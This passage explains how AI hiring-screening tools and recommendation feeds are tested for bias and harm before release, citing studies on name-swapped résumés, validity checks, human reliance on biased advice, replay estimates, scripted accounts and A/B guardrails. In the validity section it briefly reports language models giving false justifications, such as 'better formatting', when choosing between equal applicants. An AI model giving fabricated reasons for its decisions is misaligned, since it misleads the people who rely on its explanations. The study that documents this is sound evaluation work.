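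Economists ran this test on people long before anyone ran it on software. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan took real résumés from job websites, removed the names, and swapped in schools and employers from another city. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to find first names that were much more common among Black babies or among White babies, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people didn't think of them as Black names. They assigned the remaining names at random, sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and counted the callbacks.

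Applicants with White names got about one callback for every 10 résumés, and applicants with Black names got one for every 15. A White name brought as many extra callbacks as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised callbacks by nearly 30% for applicants with White names and by less for those with Black names.

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the test with more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points. BNN Bloomberg's *Job Applicants With Black Names Still Less Likely to Get Interviews* reports that about 20% of the companies accounted for roughly half of the discrimination. The average gap between men and women was not significant, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

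Testers can run far more matched résumés through a screening tool than they can send to a recruiter, and they can do it before any real applicant is involved. A recruiter would get suspicious if the same résumé arrived under 50 names, but a tool can score all 50 in a few minutes.

### Fourteen language models, 24,024 pairs each

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, took about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers told 14 language models to act as an HR manager, showed them one applicant at a time, and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen.

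GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, advanced 91% of the applicants. It made the same decision for both applicants in most pairs, so only the remaining pairs show which group it favoured. It advanced only the applicant with the White name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

McNemar's test checks whether luck could explain this. If names made no difference, each of the 1,396 split pairs would be like a coin toss, and about half would go each way. The test statistic is

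χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the two kinds of split pair. Here it is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. Luck alone would push it above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The two-proportion test from the previous section would give a z of about 8 on the same data, while McNemar's result is equivalent to a z of nearly 14. McNemar's test is more sensitive because it compares each applicant with their own twin, so differences between jobs and between applicants' qualifications don't add noise.

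Here are six of the 14 models, with the gap in percentage points:

| Model | Released | Applicants advanced | Gap (White minus Black) | Only White name advanced | Only Black name advanced | Pairs that split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
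| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% |

None of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, two more did so by margins that could be due to chance given how many models the researchers tested, and four showed no significant gap. In the comparison by sex, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

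Gao and colleagues suspect that developers trained later models to avoid the old bias and overcorrected. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it, and their evidence about the older generation comes from a single model. They also used only one prompt, which included the company, job title, location and date of each posting, but no requirements. A model with so little to judge an applicant by might rely on the name more than it would in a real screening tool.

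These gaps are small by the standards of the previous section. GPT-3.5's impact ratio for Black names is about 0.98, and Llama-3.1-8B's ratio for White names is about 0.93, so the four-fifths rule would flag neither. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the ratio was about 0.67. But applying to another employer may not help someone avoid bias if both employers use the same model.

### When names matter but neither group loses

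GPT-5.4-mini treated the two applicants differently in 7.4% of pairs, more often than GPT-3.5 did. Unlike GPT-3.5, it shows no significant gap between Black and White names, because the differences favored each group about equally often.

GPT-oss-120b is a more extreme case. It advanced only 13% of applicants, or about 6,200, and for 2,803 of them it rejected the other applicant in the matched pair. So about 45% of its successful applicants would have failed under the other name in their pair.

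Some of these splits may have nothing to do with names, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. The researchers chose settings meant to prevent this, but those settings don't always work, and the study didn't measure how often the answers still changed when a request was repeated.

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested whether an applicant's name changes how language models summarize a résumé. They had four models write nearly a million summaries of invented résumés, each under eight names suggesting different races and sexes, and ran every request twice. Each summary had three sentences of facts and one on how well the applicant suited the job. Changing the name altered the wording slightly more than repeating the request did. The facts stayed largely the same. Most of the variation was in the sentence about suitability, and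 it was usually slight but occasionally large. When a language model then made hiring decisions from the summaries, the name could change the outcome, but no group consistently did worse.

A bias report that gives only impact ratios would miss this problem. It may not be discrimination against a group, but it is still a bad way to choose staff, and an applicant who loses an interview because of their name is not helped when someone else gains one. Along with the net gap, a tester should report the number of matched pairs that received different outcomes, and compare it with how often outcomes differ when the same application is submitted twice.

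### Why studies reach different answers

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found what looks like the opposite of the 2026 results. They tested three embedding models, which turn each résumé and job description into a list of numbers and rank the résumés by how close their numbers are to the job's. They added names to over 500 real résumés and looked at the top 10% for each job. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%, and White men's names did better than Black men's in every test.

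These percentages count how often one group won, not by how much. The result also depended on how common the names were. In the main test, the White names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large collection of text, which is roughly the ratio of the two populations in the US. When the researchers used White names that were as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names winning 51.9% of the tests and White names 22.2%.

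So the models were responding at least partly to how familiar a name was, and someone with a rare name loses out whether or not the models also respond to race. The first version is better for predicting what happens to real applicants, because their names do differ in familiarity. The second is better for finding out whether the models respond to race itself.

Studies can also disagree because they ask the model to make different decisions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, on the same résumés under men's and women's names. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire the women, but most models offered women less pay. A vendor that tested only the hiring decision would conclude that its tool favoured women.

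Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a similar pay gap with résumés that varied more than the name. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering both sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. One version might describe "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)" as an "understanding" professional, and another might describe "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)" as a "technical" one, with the same jobs, education and skills listed for both. All five models estimated average salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. The differences between racial groups were less consistent.

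But an employer might have a legitimate reason to pay a "technical lead" more than a "people manager", and in this study the men were more likely to have the first label. The researchers therefore ran a further test on 300 résumés, keeping the descriptions the same and changing only the name, title and pronouns. Three of the four models still estimated higher pay for the man when asked to act as an ordinary recruiter, but only one did when asked to act as a senior HR expert. Where the effect of changing these details was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the total gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

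Men and women often write about themselves differently in their résumés. Wilson and Caliskan cite research that found words such as "cared" more often in women's résumés and words such as "repaired" more often in men's. A test that changes only the name can't detect whether a tool scores résumés higher for containing "repaired".

### Why testing the model doesn't clear the product

Small changes in how a screening tool uses a language model can change the result of a bias test. A vendor that chooses a model because it did well in a published study could therefore be wrong to tell customers that its tool is unbiased.

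The prompt affects a model's hiring decisions. When Gerszberg and colleagues asked models to explain their decisions, the models hired between 15% and 40% fewer people. Telling them to be fair and unbiased didn't reliably reduce bias. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female applicants, a much larger gap than any Gao and colleagues found with their bare prompt.

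Leaving the name out can also change a score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless ones and found that one model scored an underqualified applicant lower with a man's or a woman's name than with no name. If an employer's software fails to read the names on some résumés, those applicants may get an advantage or a penalty that comparing men with women would not detect.

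The order of the candidates matters too. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and asked four recent models to judge them in six ways:

- shortlist or reject
- a rating from 1 to 5
- a score from 0 to 100
- a checklist of which qualifications are present
- a choice between two résumés
- a ranking of four résumés

When choosing between two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one more often if it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. The strongest of four résumés was also picked most often when it came last. A tester who always put the White applicant second could easily mistake this order effect for racial bias, so each pair has to be tested in both orders.

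Bias can also change over time. OpenAI's models favoured White names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no significant gap in 2026. A vendor that updates its model may therefore get a different bias even if its own code stays the same.

The finished product also has a parser, the employer's list of requirements and a cutoff, any of which could create a gap or remove one. Roy and colleagues conclude that an audit should cover the whole system as the employer has set it up. For the same reason, Gao and colleagues' results aren't evidence that any product discriminates, including the tools at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*. To find out, a tester has to upload the matched résumés to the product itself, in the file formats applicants use, with a real job description and the employer's real cutoff.

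### Does a better qualification raise the score?

A tool that chose applicants at random or rejected everybody would show no bias for or against any name. To find out whether a tool judges applicants well, the tester can instead keep the applicant the same and change a qualification.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built matched résumés from 186 real job descriptions. They used language models to list each job's required and preferred qualifications and to write a résumé that met exactly the requirements. They then made worse versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and better versions by adding preferred ones. In each pair, one applicant had all of the other's qualifications and at least one more, so that applicant was the right choice. The researchers also made pairs of equally qualified applicants, where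 the right answer was that neither was better.

The table shows how often five of the nine models were right. It gives ranges because two different models wrote the résumés, and the last column covers only software jobs.

| Model | Picked the better applicant, one qualification apart | Picked the better applicant, three apart | Recognised equal applicants as equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
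| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

Llama 3.3 70B shows that a tool can look fair and still choose badly. It was excellent at treating equally qualified applicants the same, but it often did so even when one applicant was better. In 94% of the cases where it failed to pick the better applicant, it made no choice. A vendor that tested it only with matched résumés would have seen good results and missed this flaw.

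Llama 3.1 8B had the opposite problem and nearly always picked a winner. When models chose between equal applicants, their output sometimes included a false reason, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

Many real systems have to rank every applicant without ties. When the researchers forced the models to choose between equally qualified applicants, several picked White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. This is further evidence that the newer models tend to be biased against the groups that used to benefit, and that developers can avoid this bias.

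The tests are easier than real screening. On real résumés from a Reddit forum, the models picked the better applicant about 9 percentage points less often. Real applicants also rarely differ so clearly. One may have more experience while the other knows the right software, and people may not agree on who is better. Nobody in the study went on to do the job, so the study can't show whether high scores predict good work. The tests can still identify a tool that fails at the easy cases.

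Roy and colleagues used the same approach on newer models and still found failures. MiniMax-M3 gave one résumé for a software engineering job an average score of 72. When the researchers removed three required qualifications, the score fell to 59.5, so the model had evidently detected the change. But when they asked it to shortlist or reject, it shortlisted both versions every time. On the checklist, models reliably detected added qualifications, but the rate at which they detected missing required ones ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

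Scores from 0 to 100 responded best to changes in qualifications, but the same score means different things from different models. The cutoff that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If an employer sets a cutoff of 65 and its vendor then switches between these models, the employer's standards change without anyone deciding to change them.

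The study also tested surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have constitutional protection from discrimination. It found no significant difference on average, though individual scores could vary a lot. One model scored the same weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked out examples like this afterwards, and some showed a difference in the opposite direction, so these examples are evidence of unstable scoring rather than caste bias.

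### What disabled applicants need tested separately

A name doesn't reveal that someone is deaf or autistic, so a matched-name test can't show how a tool treats disabled people. This omission matters because human employers discriminate heavily against disabled applicants. Keita and colleagues cite a review of field experiments from 2005 to 2020, which found that this discrimination was at least as severe as discrimination against ethnic minorities.

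A tester can adapt the method by adding a line that mentions a disability. In a 2024 experiment by Glazko and colleagues, which Wilson and Caliskan describe, ChatGPT ranked résumés highest in only 25% of cases when they mentioned disability as part of an award, although awards normally help an applicant. According to Keita and colleagues, instructions to be fair reduced the bias in that study, but such instructions have been unreliable elsewhere, so a vendor would have to check that they work in its own product.

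One test can't cover every disability. A model might raise a résumé's score for an award from a deaf professionals' association but lower it for an award that mentions depression. Many disabled people never mention their condition but have a gap in their work history because of it. The tester needs a separate set of résumé pairs for each of these cases, including one in which the only difference is a year of medical leave.

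Matched résumés can't test the parts of hiring that don't involve a résumé. The complaint against HireVue and Intuit, for example, concerns captions and speech recognition in a video interview. To test such a tool, a vendor could ask deaf and hearing people to record the same answers, compare the transcripts for errors, and check whether the errors changed the scores. For a timed online test, the vendor would need to check whether people who use screen readers can finish, and whether a request for extra time reaches someone who can grant it. These checks require disabled testers, and a model that has passed every résumé test could still fail them.

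### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

Human review guards against a biased hiring tool only if the reviewer notices when the tool is wrong. Employers often answer concerns about bias by saying that a person makes the final decision. In one survey, 80% of organisations that used AI in hiring said they didn't reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

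*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 528 people in the United States. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two of the applicants were White men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good résumés. The fifth was unqualified, both to disguise the study's purpose and to check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant therefore had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

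Participants did this four times, first without help and then with recommendations they thought came from an AI. The last three rounds, in random order, had neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real embedding models had ranked similar résumés. The severely biased recommendations always included both applicants from one group and neither from the other.

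For well-paid jobs such as construction manager, the results were:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White applicants | How often people favoured White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

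People chose evenly between groups when they had no recommendations, but when the recommendations were moderately biased, they reproduced the bias almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. They resisted severe bias slightly, perhaps because it was easier to notice, but still followed it about nine times out of ten.

The participants had little reason to disagree with the AI, because the four good applicants were equally qualified. People might resist more if the tool recommended someone obviously less suitable. But a recruiter with hundreds of applications will often have to choose between people who look about equally good, and in those cases the tool's bias could decide who gets an interview.

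The participants were also paid online volunteers, not professional recruiters. In 15% of the original trials they picked the unqualified applicant, which professionals would presumably do less often. The researchers excluded those trials, so the results come from trials in which people were paying at least some attention. They also discarded several hundred trials because of an error in how often the AI had recommended each group. Hiring experience didn't seem to make people less likely to follow the AI, though this analysis was exploratory.

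Distrusting the AI didn't reliably protect people from its influence. People who rated its recommendations as poor were still much less likely to favour White applicants for well-paid jobs when the AI was severely biased against those applicants. Asking recruiters whether they rely on the tool therefore can't establish that they judge applicants independently.

The researchers also tested a possible remedy by having some participants take an implicit association test before choosing applicants and others take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with words or pictures about status, and companies use similar tests in unconscious bias training. Taking it first made people up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who went against racial stereotypes, such as Black applicants for well-paid jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of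 the individual comparisons were. The test changed whom people chose in general, but the study didn't establish that it made them follow biased recommendations any less.

People chose evenly when they had no recommendations, so an employer could ask recruiters to make their own choices before seeing the tool's. The experiment didn't test whether people would keep those choices after seeing the tool's recommendations. Recruiters would also have to read all the résumés, which employers usually buy the tool to avoid.

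## How can a recommendation system be tested before all users get it?

A tester can submit the same résumé to a hiring tool twice and compare the scores. Feeds are harder to test because each recommendation depends on how the user responded to earlier ones, so a harmful pattern may appear only after hundreds of videos. Platforms can look for such patterns before a full release in several ways, ranging from asking people to describe what might go wrong, which takes the fewest resources, to running tests with millions of users, which is the most informative.

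### Writing a scenario that a test can check

*Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) recommends breaking broad risks, such as harm to mental health, into scenarios. Each scenario specifies the people affected, their relevant characteristics, the harm, the part of the platform involved and any wider effect on society. In the paper's example, TikTok's "For You" feed shows too many videos about self-harm to a user in their early twenties who is going through a personal crisis.

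Before this can be tested, somebody has to decide which videos count as self-harm content, including whether a recovery diary does, and how many are too many. The finished criterion might be: "After a week of lingering on sad videos for an hour a day, an account sees at most 2 self-harm videos per 1,000, and no more than it would see under the current ranking model." These numbers are invented, but the tester should set the real ones before running the test, since it is tempting afterwards to choose a limit that the change meets.

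Ofcom, the British regulator, sorts measures of safety into process, risk and harm, with a possible fourth kind for unintended outcomes, according to Mondaq's *Evaluating Online Safety Measures*. In this scenario, a process measure could be the share of self-harm videos the platform's filter catches. The number of such videos the account sees would measure risk, and the viewer's state of mind a month later would measure harm. An unintended outcome might be that the filter also hides videos from recovery charities. A tester can measure all of these without real viewers, except for the harm.

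A poor measure can improve while the feed stays the same. If the tester counts self-harm videos by their hashtags, the platform can lower the count by banning those hashtags. But users may just have switched to others, as Meßmer and Degeling point out.

Scenarios also cover only what someone has thought of. Meta's staff could test what Instagram recommended to groomers in 2019 because someone had thought to ask. Meßmer and Degeling therefore want representatives of affected groups to help write the scenarios. Someone who has recovered from an eating disorder, for example, may know search terms that an engineer doesn't.

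### Replaying stored data

Platforms keep records of what they showed people and how those people responded. They can use the records to estimate how users would respond to a new ranking model without showing anyone anything new. Averaging the old responses won't work, because the new model would choose different items. The standard correction, called inverse propensity scoring, gives more weight to the items that the new model would show more often:

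estimate = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × (qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here n is the number of recorded recommendations, and rᵢ is the user's response to recommendation i, such as 1 for a complaint and 0 for none. The old system showed that item to that user at that moment with probability pᵢ, and the new system would show it with probability qᵢ.

Suppose the old system chose between two videos for a certain kind of user. It showed a cooking video 90% of the time and a dieting video 10% of the time. The new system would show each half the time. The platform has 1,000 records:

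| Video | Times shown | Complaints | Weight (q / p) | Weighted complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 900 | 18 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 10 |
| Dieting | 100 | 10 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 50 |

Under the old system, 28 of the 1,000 recommendations (2.8%) led to complaints. The estimate for the new system is 60 in 1,000 (6%), because half of the users would complain at a rate of 2% and the other half at 10%. This estimate is correct if people keep responding as they did before.

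Now suppose the old system had shown the dieting video only once in 1,000 times. That one record gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.001, or 500. If the viewer complained, the estimate for the new system is 51%. If they didn't, it is 1%. Estimates from many sets of records would average out to the true figure, which is still 6%, but no single set of this size would give an answer close to it. If the old system never showed the video, there is no record to weight, and the method treats the video as though it caused no complaints.

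Engineers often cap the weights to stop one record from dominating the estimate. With a cap of 10, the estimate would be 1% or 2%, which is steadier but far too low. This error is a problem for safety testing because a new system is most likely to cause new harm through items the old one rarely showed.

More data helps, but even a large platform with billions of records nearly always lacks records of the exact feed that a new model would produce, because a feed is a list of dozens of posts and hardly any two users get the same list. Many ranking models also show whatever scores highest, which makes p either 1 or 0. To use this method, a platform has to add some randomness to its recommendations and record the probabilities.

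Replay also can't show how a user would have behaved beyond a single recommendation. Someone who watched the dieting video would have spent the next hour differently, and nobody recorded that hour. *AgentX* (2026), which describes how the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou tests changes to its feeds, warns that a change may improve an internal score while hurting users' long-term experience. Kuaishou treats results from live users as decisive. Replay is useful for discarding bad ideas with little effort, but a good replay result is weak evidence that a change is safe.

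### Simulated users

A simulation can follow a user for longer. *ARTAI* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype for auditors, built around a public dataset of short videos and people's responses to them. The auditor defines groups of artificial users, perhaps with the same interests but slightly different viewing histories. These users choose from a recommendation system's suggestions, and the software classifies the suggested videos and reports how the mix changes over time. The paper contains no results.

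The results of such a simulation depend on how the artificial users choose. One of the rules in *ARTAI* makes them likely to pick whatever is at the top of the list. If real teenagers who feel low look further down for sad videos, a simulation using that rule will miss this behavior. But a developer can run two versions of a ranking model on the same artificial users in an afternoon, and if one version fills their feeds with dieting videos, the developer can reject it without trying it on people.

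### Scripted accounts, and one run by a language model

Scripted accounts use the real service, so the tester has to imitate only the user. The usual script has an account watch every video about a topic to the end and skip the rest. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-4o decided what each account did. The researchers wrote 14 personas from US census data and a survey-based classification of political views. They gave each persona 80 accounts on X, or 1,120 in all.

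The accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. Each had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes, half on the "For You" feed and half on the chronological "Following" feed. For every post, the model read the text and chose to like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts saw over 200,000 posts. The table shows how much more common each kind of post was in the "For You" feed:

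| Kind of post | Share of "Following" feed | Change, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

*\* Could be due to chance.*

The left-leaning accounts saw far more toxic posts, while the right-leaning accounts saw about the same number. A platform that looked only at the average, in the first column of changes, would wrongly conclude that everyone saw somewhat more.

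The researchers also tested whether X responds to who a user appears to be. Within each persona, they gave 20 accounts a different location, 20 a different age and 20 a name suggesting a different gender, while GPT-4o kept acting on the same instructions. Averaged over all personas, none of these changes had a significant effect after correction for the number of comparisons. But 26 of the 252 results for individual personas were significant, and chance alone would produce about 13. X therefore seems to respond to these details differently for different users, though the study can't establish which of the 26 results are real.

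Morosini and colleagues suggest that platforms could run such accounts in a closed copy of the service before releasing a change. The platform would keep the personas fixed and swap the ranking model, so any consistent difference in the accounts' recommendations would come from the model.

### Do scripts behave like people?

GPT-4o might not use X as a person with the same politics would. The researchers told it to interact with at least one in every five posts, which is probably more than many people do. If it tends to open the replies to hostile posts when it plays a progressive, X would show those accounts more hostility, and some of the 80% would be due to GPT-4o. The accounts were also new, so X had no history to use, and the weeks around an election are unusual.

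*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) gives more reasons for doubt. The team spent about nine person-months trying to repeat earlier studies that had used scripted accounts to study what influences TikTok's feed. One of those studies had found that following an account mattered most, but about three and a half years later, Mosnar and colleagues found that watch time did. They also found that the follow button on TikTok's website didn't seem to work, even for accounts that people ran by hand. Small changes to the script altered the results, and so did the choice of measure, sometimes completely.

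When the researchers repeated some of their own tests shortly afterwards, the conclusions held. This suggests that tests with scripted accounts can produce consistent results for a feed as it is now, which is what a pre-release test needs. Older results are unreliable because TikTok has changed and the scripts weren't identical.

Testers can make scripts more realistic by basing them on real behaviour. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) used a survey of 683 adolescents aged 12 to 17 to decide how its accounts on the Chinese video apps Douyin and Kwai should like and follow. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) trained accounts on TikTok and then cloned them to compare the app's feed controls from the same starting point. A platform could also clone an account, then use the old ranking model for one copy and the new model for the other.

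Platforms also avoid problems that outside researchers face. In *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of adverts shown to minors on TikTok, researchers had to keep their accounts from being banned and monitor them throughout. They had the resources to cover only four topics, one location and ten days, and they gave each account a single interest, whereas most teenagers have several. TikTok could run thousands of accounts with mixed interests and years of invented history.

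The test accounts need to represent the people most at risk. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites an experiment on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram in which accounts registered as 13-year-olds met harmful content faster and more often than older users' accounts. Testing only adult accounts would have missed this. The dataset behind *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025) came from profiles of an 8-year-old, a 16-year-old and a 16-year-old struggling with their mental health, with versions of each that varied by sex and race.

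Even with a realistic script, an account run by software can measure only what the feed shows, not how the videos affect people, such as whether they lose sleep.

### How an A/B test leads to a release

In an A/B test, the team randomly chooses which users get the new version, so a difference between large groups is very likely to come from the change. The team picks one or more success metrics that it hopes to improve, such as time spent, and several guardrail metrics, which the change must not worsen beyond a set limit.

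*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) gives a formal rule: release the change only if at least one success metric is significantly better and every guardrail metric is "significantly non-inferior", meaning that the test rules out a worsening beyond a set limit. This is stricter than requiring that the test find no significant worsening, because a test with too few users will nearly always meet that requirement.

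Suppose the limit for views of harmful videos is a rise of 0.5%. Here are three possible results, with the range of plausible values for the true change:

| Result of the test | Range | Passes if "no significant rise" is enough? | Passes if the test must rule out a rise above 0.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | −0.3% to +0.7% | Yes | No |
| Large trial of a harmless change | −0.1% to +0.1% | Yes | Yes |
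| Large trial of a slightly harmful change | +0.1% to +0.3% | No | Yes |

The stricter rule protects users from an inadequate test, but it also approves the change in the last row, which almost certainly makes things worse. It approves that change because the company has decided in advance that this much harm is acceptable.

Kuaishou's rule is more flexible. According to *AgentX*, its software first checks that the groups were alike before the test, then decides whether to keep the change, discard it or extend the test. To be kept, a change must produce a gain that is large enough and statistically significant, but worsening one guardrail metric doesn't automatically block it. The software combines several business objectives into one score. It blocks changes that cause severe damage and leaves those that cause moderate damage for people to review, who may approve them if the gain is large.

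This flexibility is reasonable because if a company has 20 independent guardrail metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of harmless changes will set off at least one. But when a measure of harm goes into the same total as revenue, enough revenue can outweigh it. Kuaishou calls its total an "exchange score", and *AgentX* gives a change that hurt retention, meaning that fewer users kept coming back, as an example of guardrail damage. A company that wants to protect children this way has to include a measure of harm to children and decide that no gain in revenue can outweigh it.

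The release rule matters more when there are many changes. In a three-week deployment at Kuaishou, AI agents turned 374 ideas into 10 changes ready for release, which together raised the time people spent on the app by 0.561%. The agents came up with the ideas and wrote the code, so the release rule replaced much of the checking that an uneasy engineer might once have done.

### The limits that Meta and TikTok reportedly set

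Companies rarely publish their guardrail limits, but two have emerged from US lawsuits. Chapman and Steinberg quote Meta's technical documentation, as cited by school districts suing the company. Meta apparently allowed a ranking change to "regress safety" by up to 0.24% for teenagers, compared with 0.1% for users as a whole.

Meta appears to have accepted a loss of safety more than twice as large for teenagers. According to an internal presentation, bullying, self-harm content and incitement to violence were already more than twice as prevalent for teenagers as the average. If the limits are percentages of the existing level, the permitted absolute rise was nearly five times as large for teenagers.

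The two limits may differ only because Meta set each one near the smallest change it could detect. Measurements of a smaller group are noisier, and a group about a sixth of the size has about 2.4 times as much random error, which is also the ratio between the two limits. The quoted line doesn't show whether Meta did this, how it measured safety, or how often a change came near the limit. Even if noise explains the difference, Meta could have run longer tests for teenagers instead of tolerating a larger loss.

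According to Chapman and Steinberg, TikTok's head of research and development wrote that the company could accept screen-time tools that cut time spent by 5% among groups such as minors and excessive users. The heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than 242 minutes a day on the app, so a 5% cut would leave them with about 230 minutes or more. In A/B tests, the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends.

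This guardrail protected TikTok's business from a safety feature. A tool that cut a teenager's use from four hours to two would have broken the limit, even though it was meant to reduce use. In TikTok's defence, allowing a 5% drop is generous in an industry that celebrates gains of half a per cent, and a company that cared only about time spent would have allowed no drop at all.

The evidence for both limits comes from documents that plaintiffs chose to help their case. In *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), Meta accuses the plaintiffs' lawyers of having "selectively cited" its documents to build a misleading narrative. Chapman and Steinberg acknowledge that the released documents mostly support the plaintiffs' arguments, and that the defendants say they haven't had a full opportunity to offer other evidence or interpretations.

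### How small losses add up

A limit on how much each release can worsen a measure doesn't limit the total across releases. If 20 releases in a row each pass but worsen the measure by 0.24%, it ends up nearly 5% worse (1.0024²⁰ ≈ 1.049). A limit of 0.1% per release would keep the total to about 2%.

Instagram launches over 500 ranking models a year. Many have no effect on safety and some improve it, so harm won't rise by the full 0.24% with every launch, which would more than triple it in a year. But engineers are usually trying to raise engagement, and a change that does so by promoting slightly worse content can pass every time. A platform can prevent the harm from building up by also setting a yearly limit shared by all teams, so that when one team uses some of it, less is left for the others.

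### What a short trial misses

Many A/B tests last only a week or two, which can be long enough to measure what people see because feeds adapt quickly. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* cites research in which TikTok amplified content matching a user's interests within about 200 recommendations, or roughly two days of videos for a typical user. The effects on people can take much longer to appear. A teenager who sees dieting videos every evening may feel no different after two weeks but have an eating disorder after a year.

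A/B tests can also miss effects that spread from one user to another. If a new ranking model makes people write 20% more abusive comments and the platform gives it to 1% of users, everyone sees about 0.2% more abuse, because everyone reads comments from both groups. A test that compares what the two groups see would show no difference, even though releasing the model to everyone would raise abuse by 20%.

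The platform could have counted the comments each group wrote as well as the ones it read. It could also have randomised whole countries or towns, since people talk mostly to others nearby. But there are far fewer countries than users, and they differ in many ways, so such a test can detect only fairly large effects.

A trial on viewers also can't predict how creators will respond to a new ranking model, so the platform has to keep measuring after the release. Creators have little reason to make different videos for a model that only 1% of the audience has, but they do have a reason after a full release. The political parties that complained to Facebook in 2019 had changed what they posted in response to a ranking that everybody already had. These habits can also outlast the design that caused them. TikTok used to allow only very short videos, and Meßmer and Degeling report that many were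 still short after it had raised the limit.

### How many users it takes to detect a rare harm

The earlier section on harm explained how a serious effect on a few people disappears in an average. Counting the people harmed avoids that problem, but it takes an enormous trial if the harm is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from a rate of p₁ to a rate of p₂, at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

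n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

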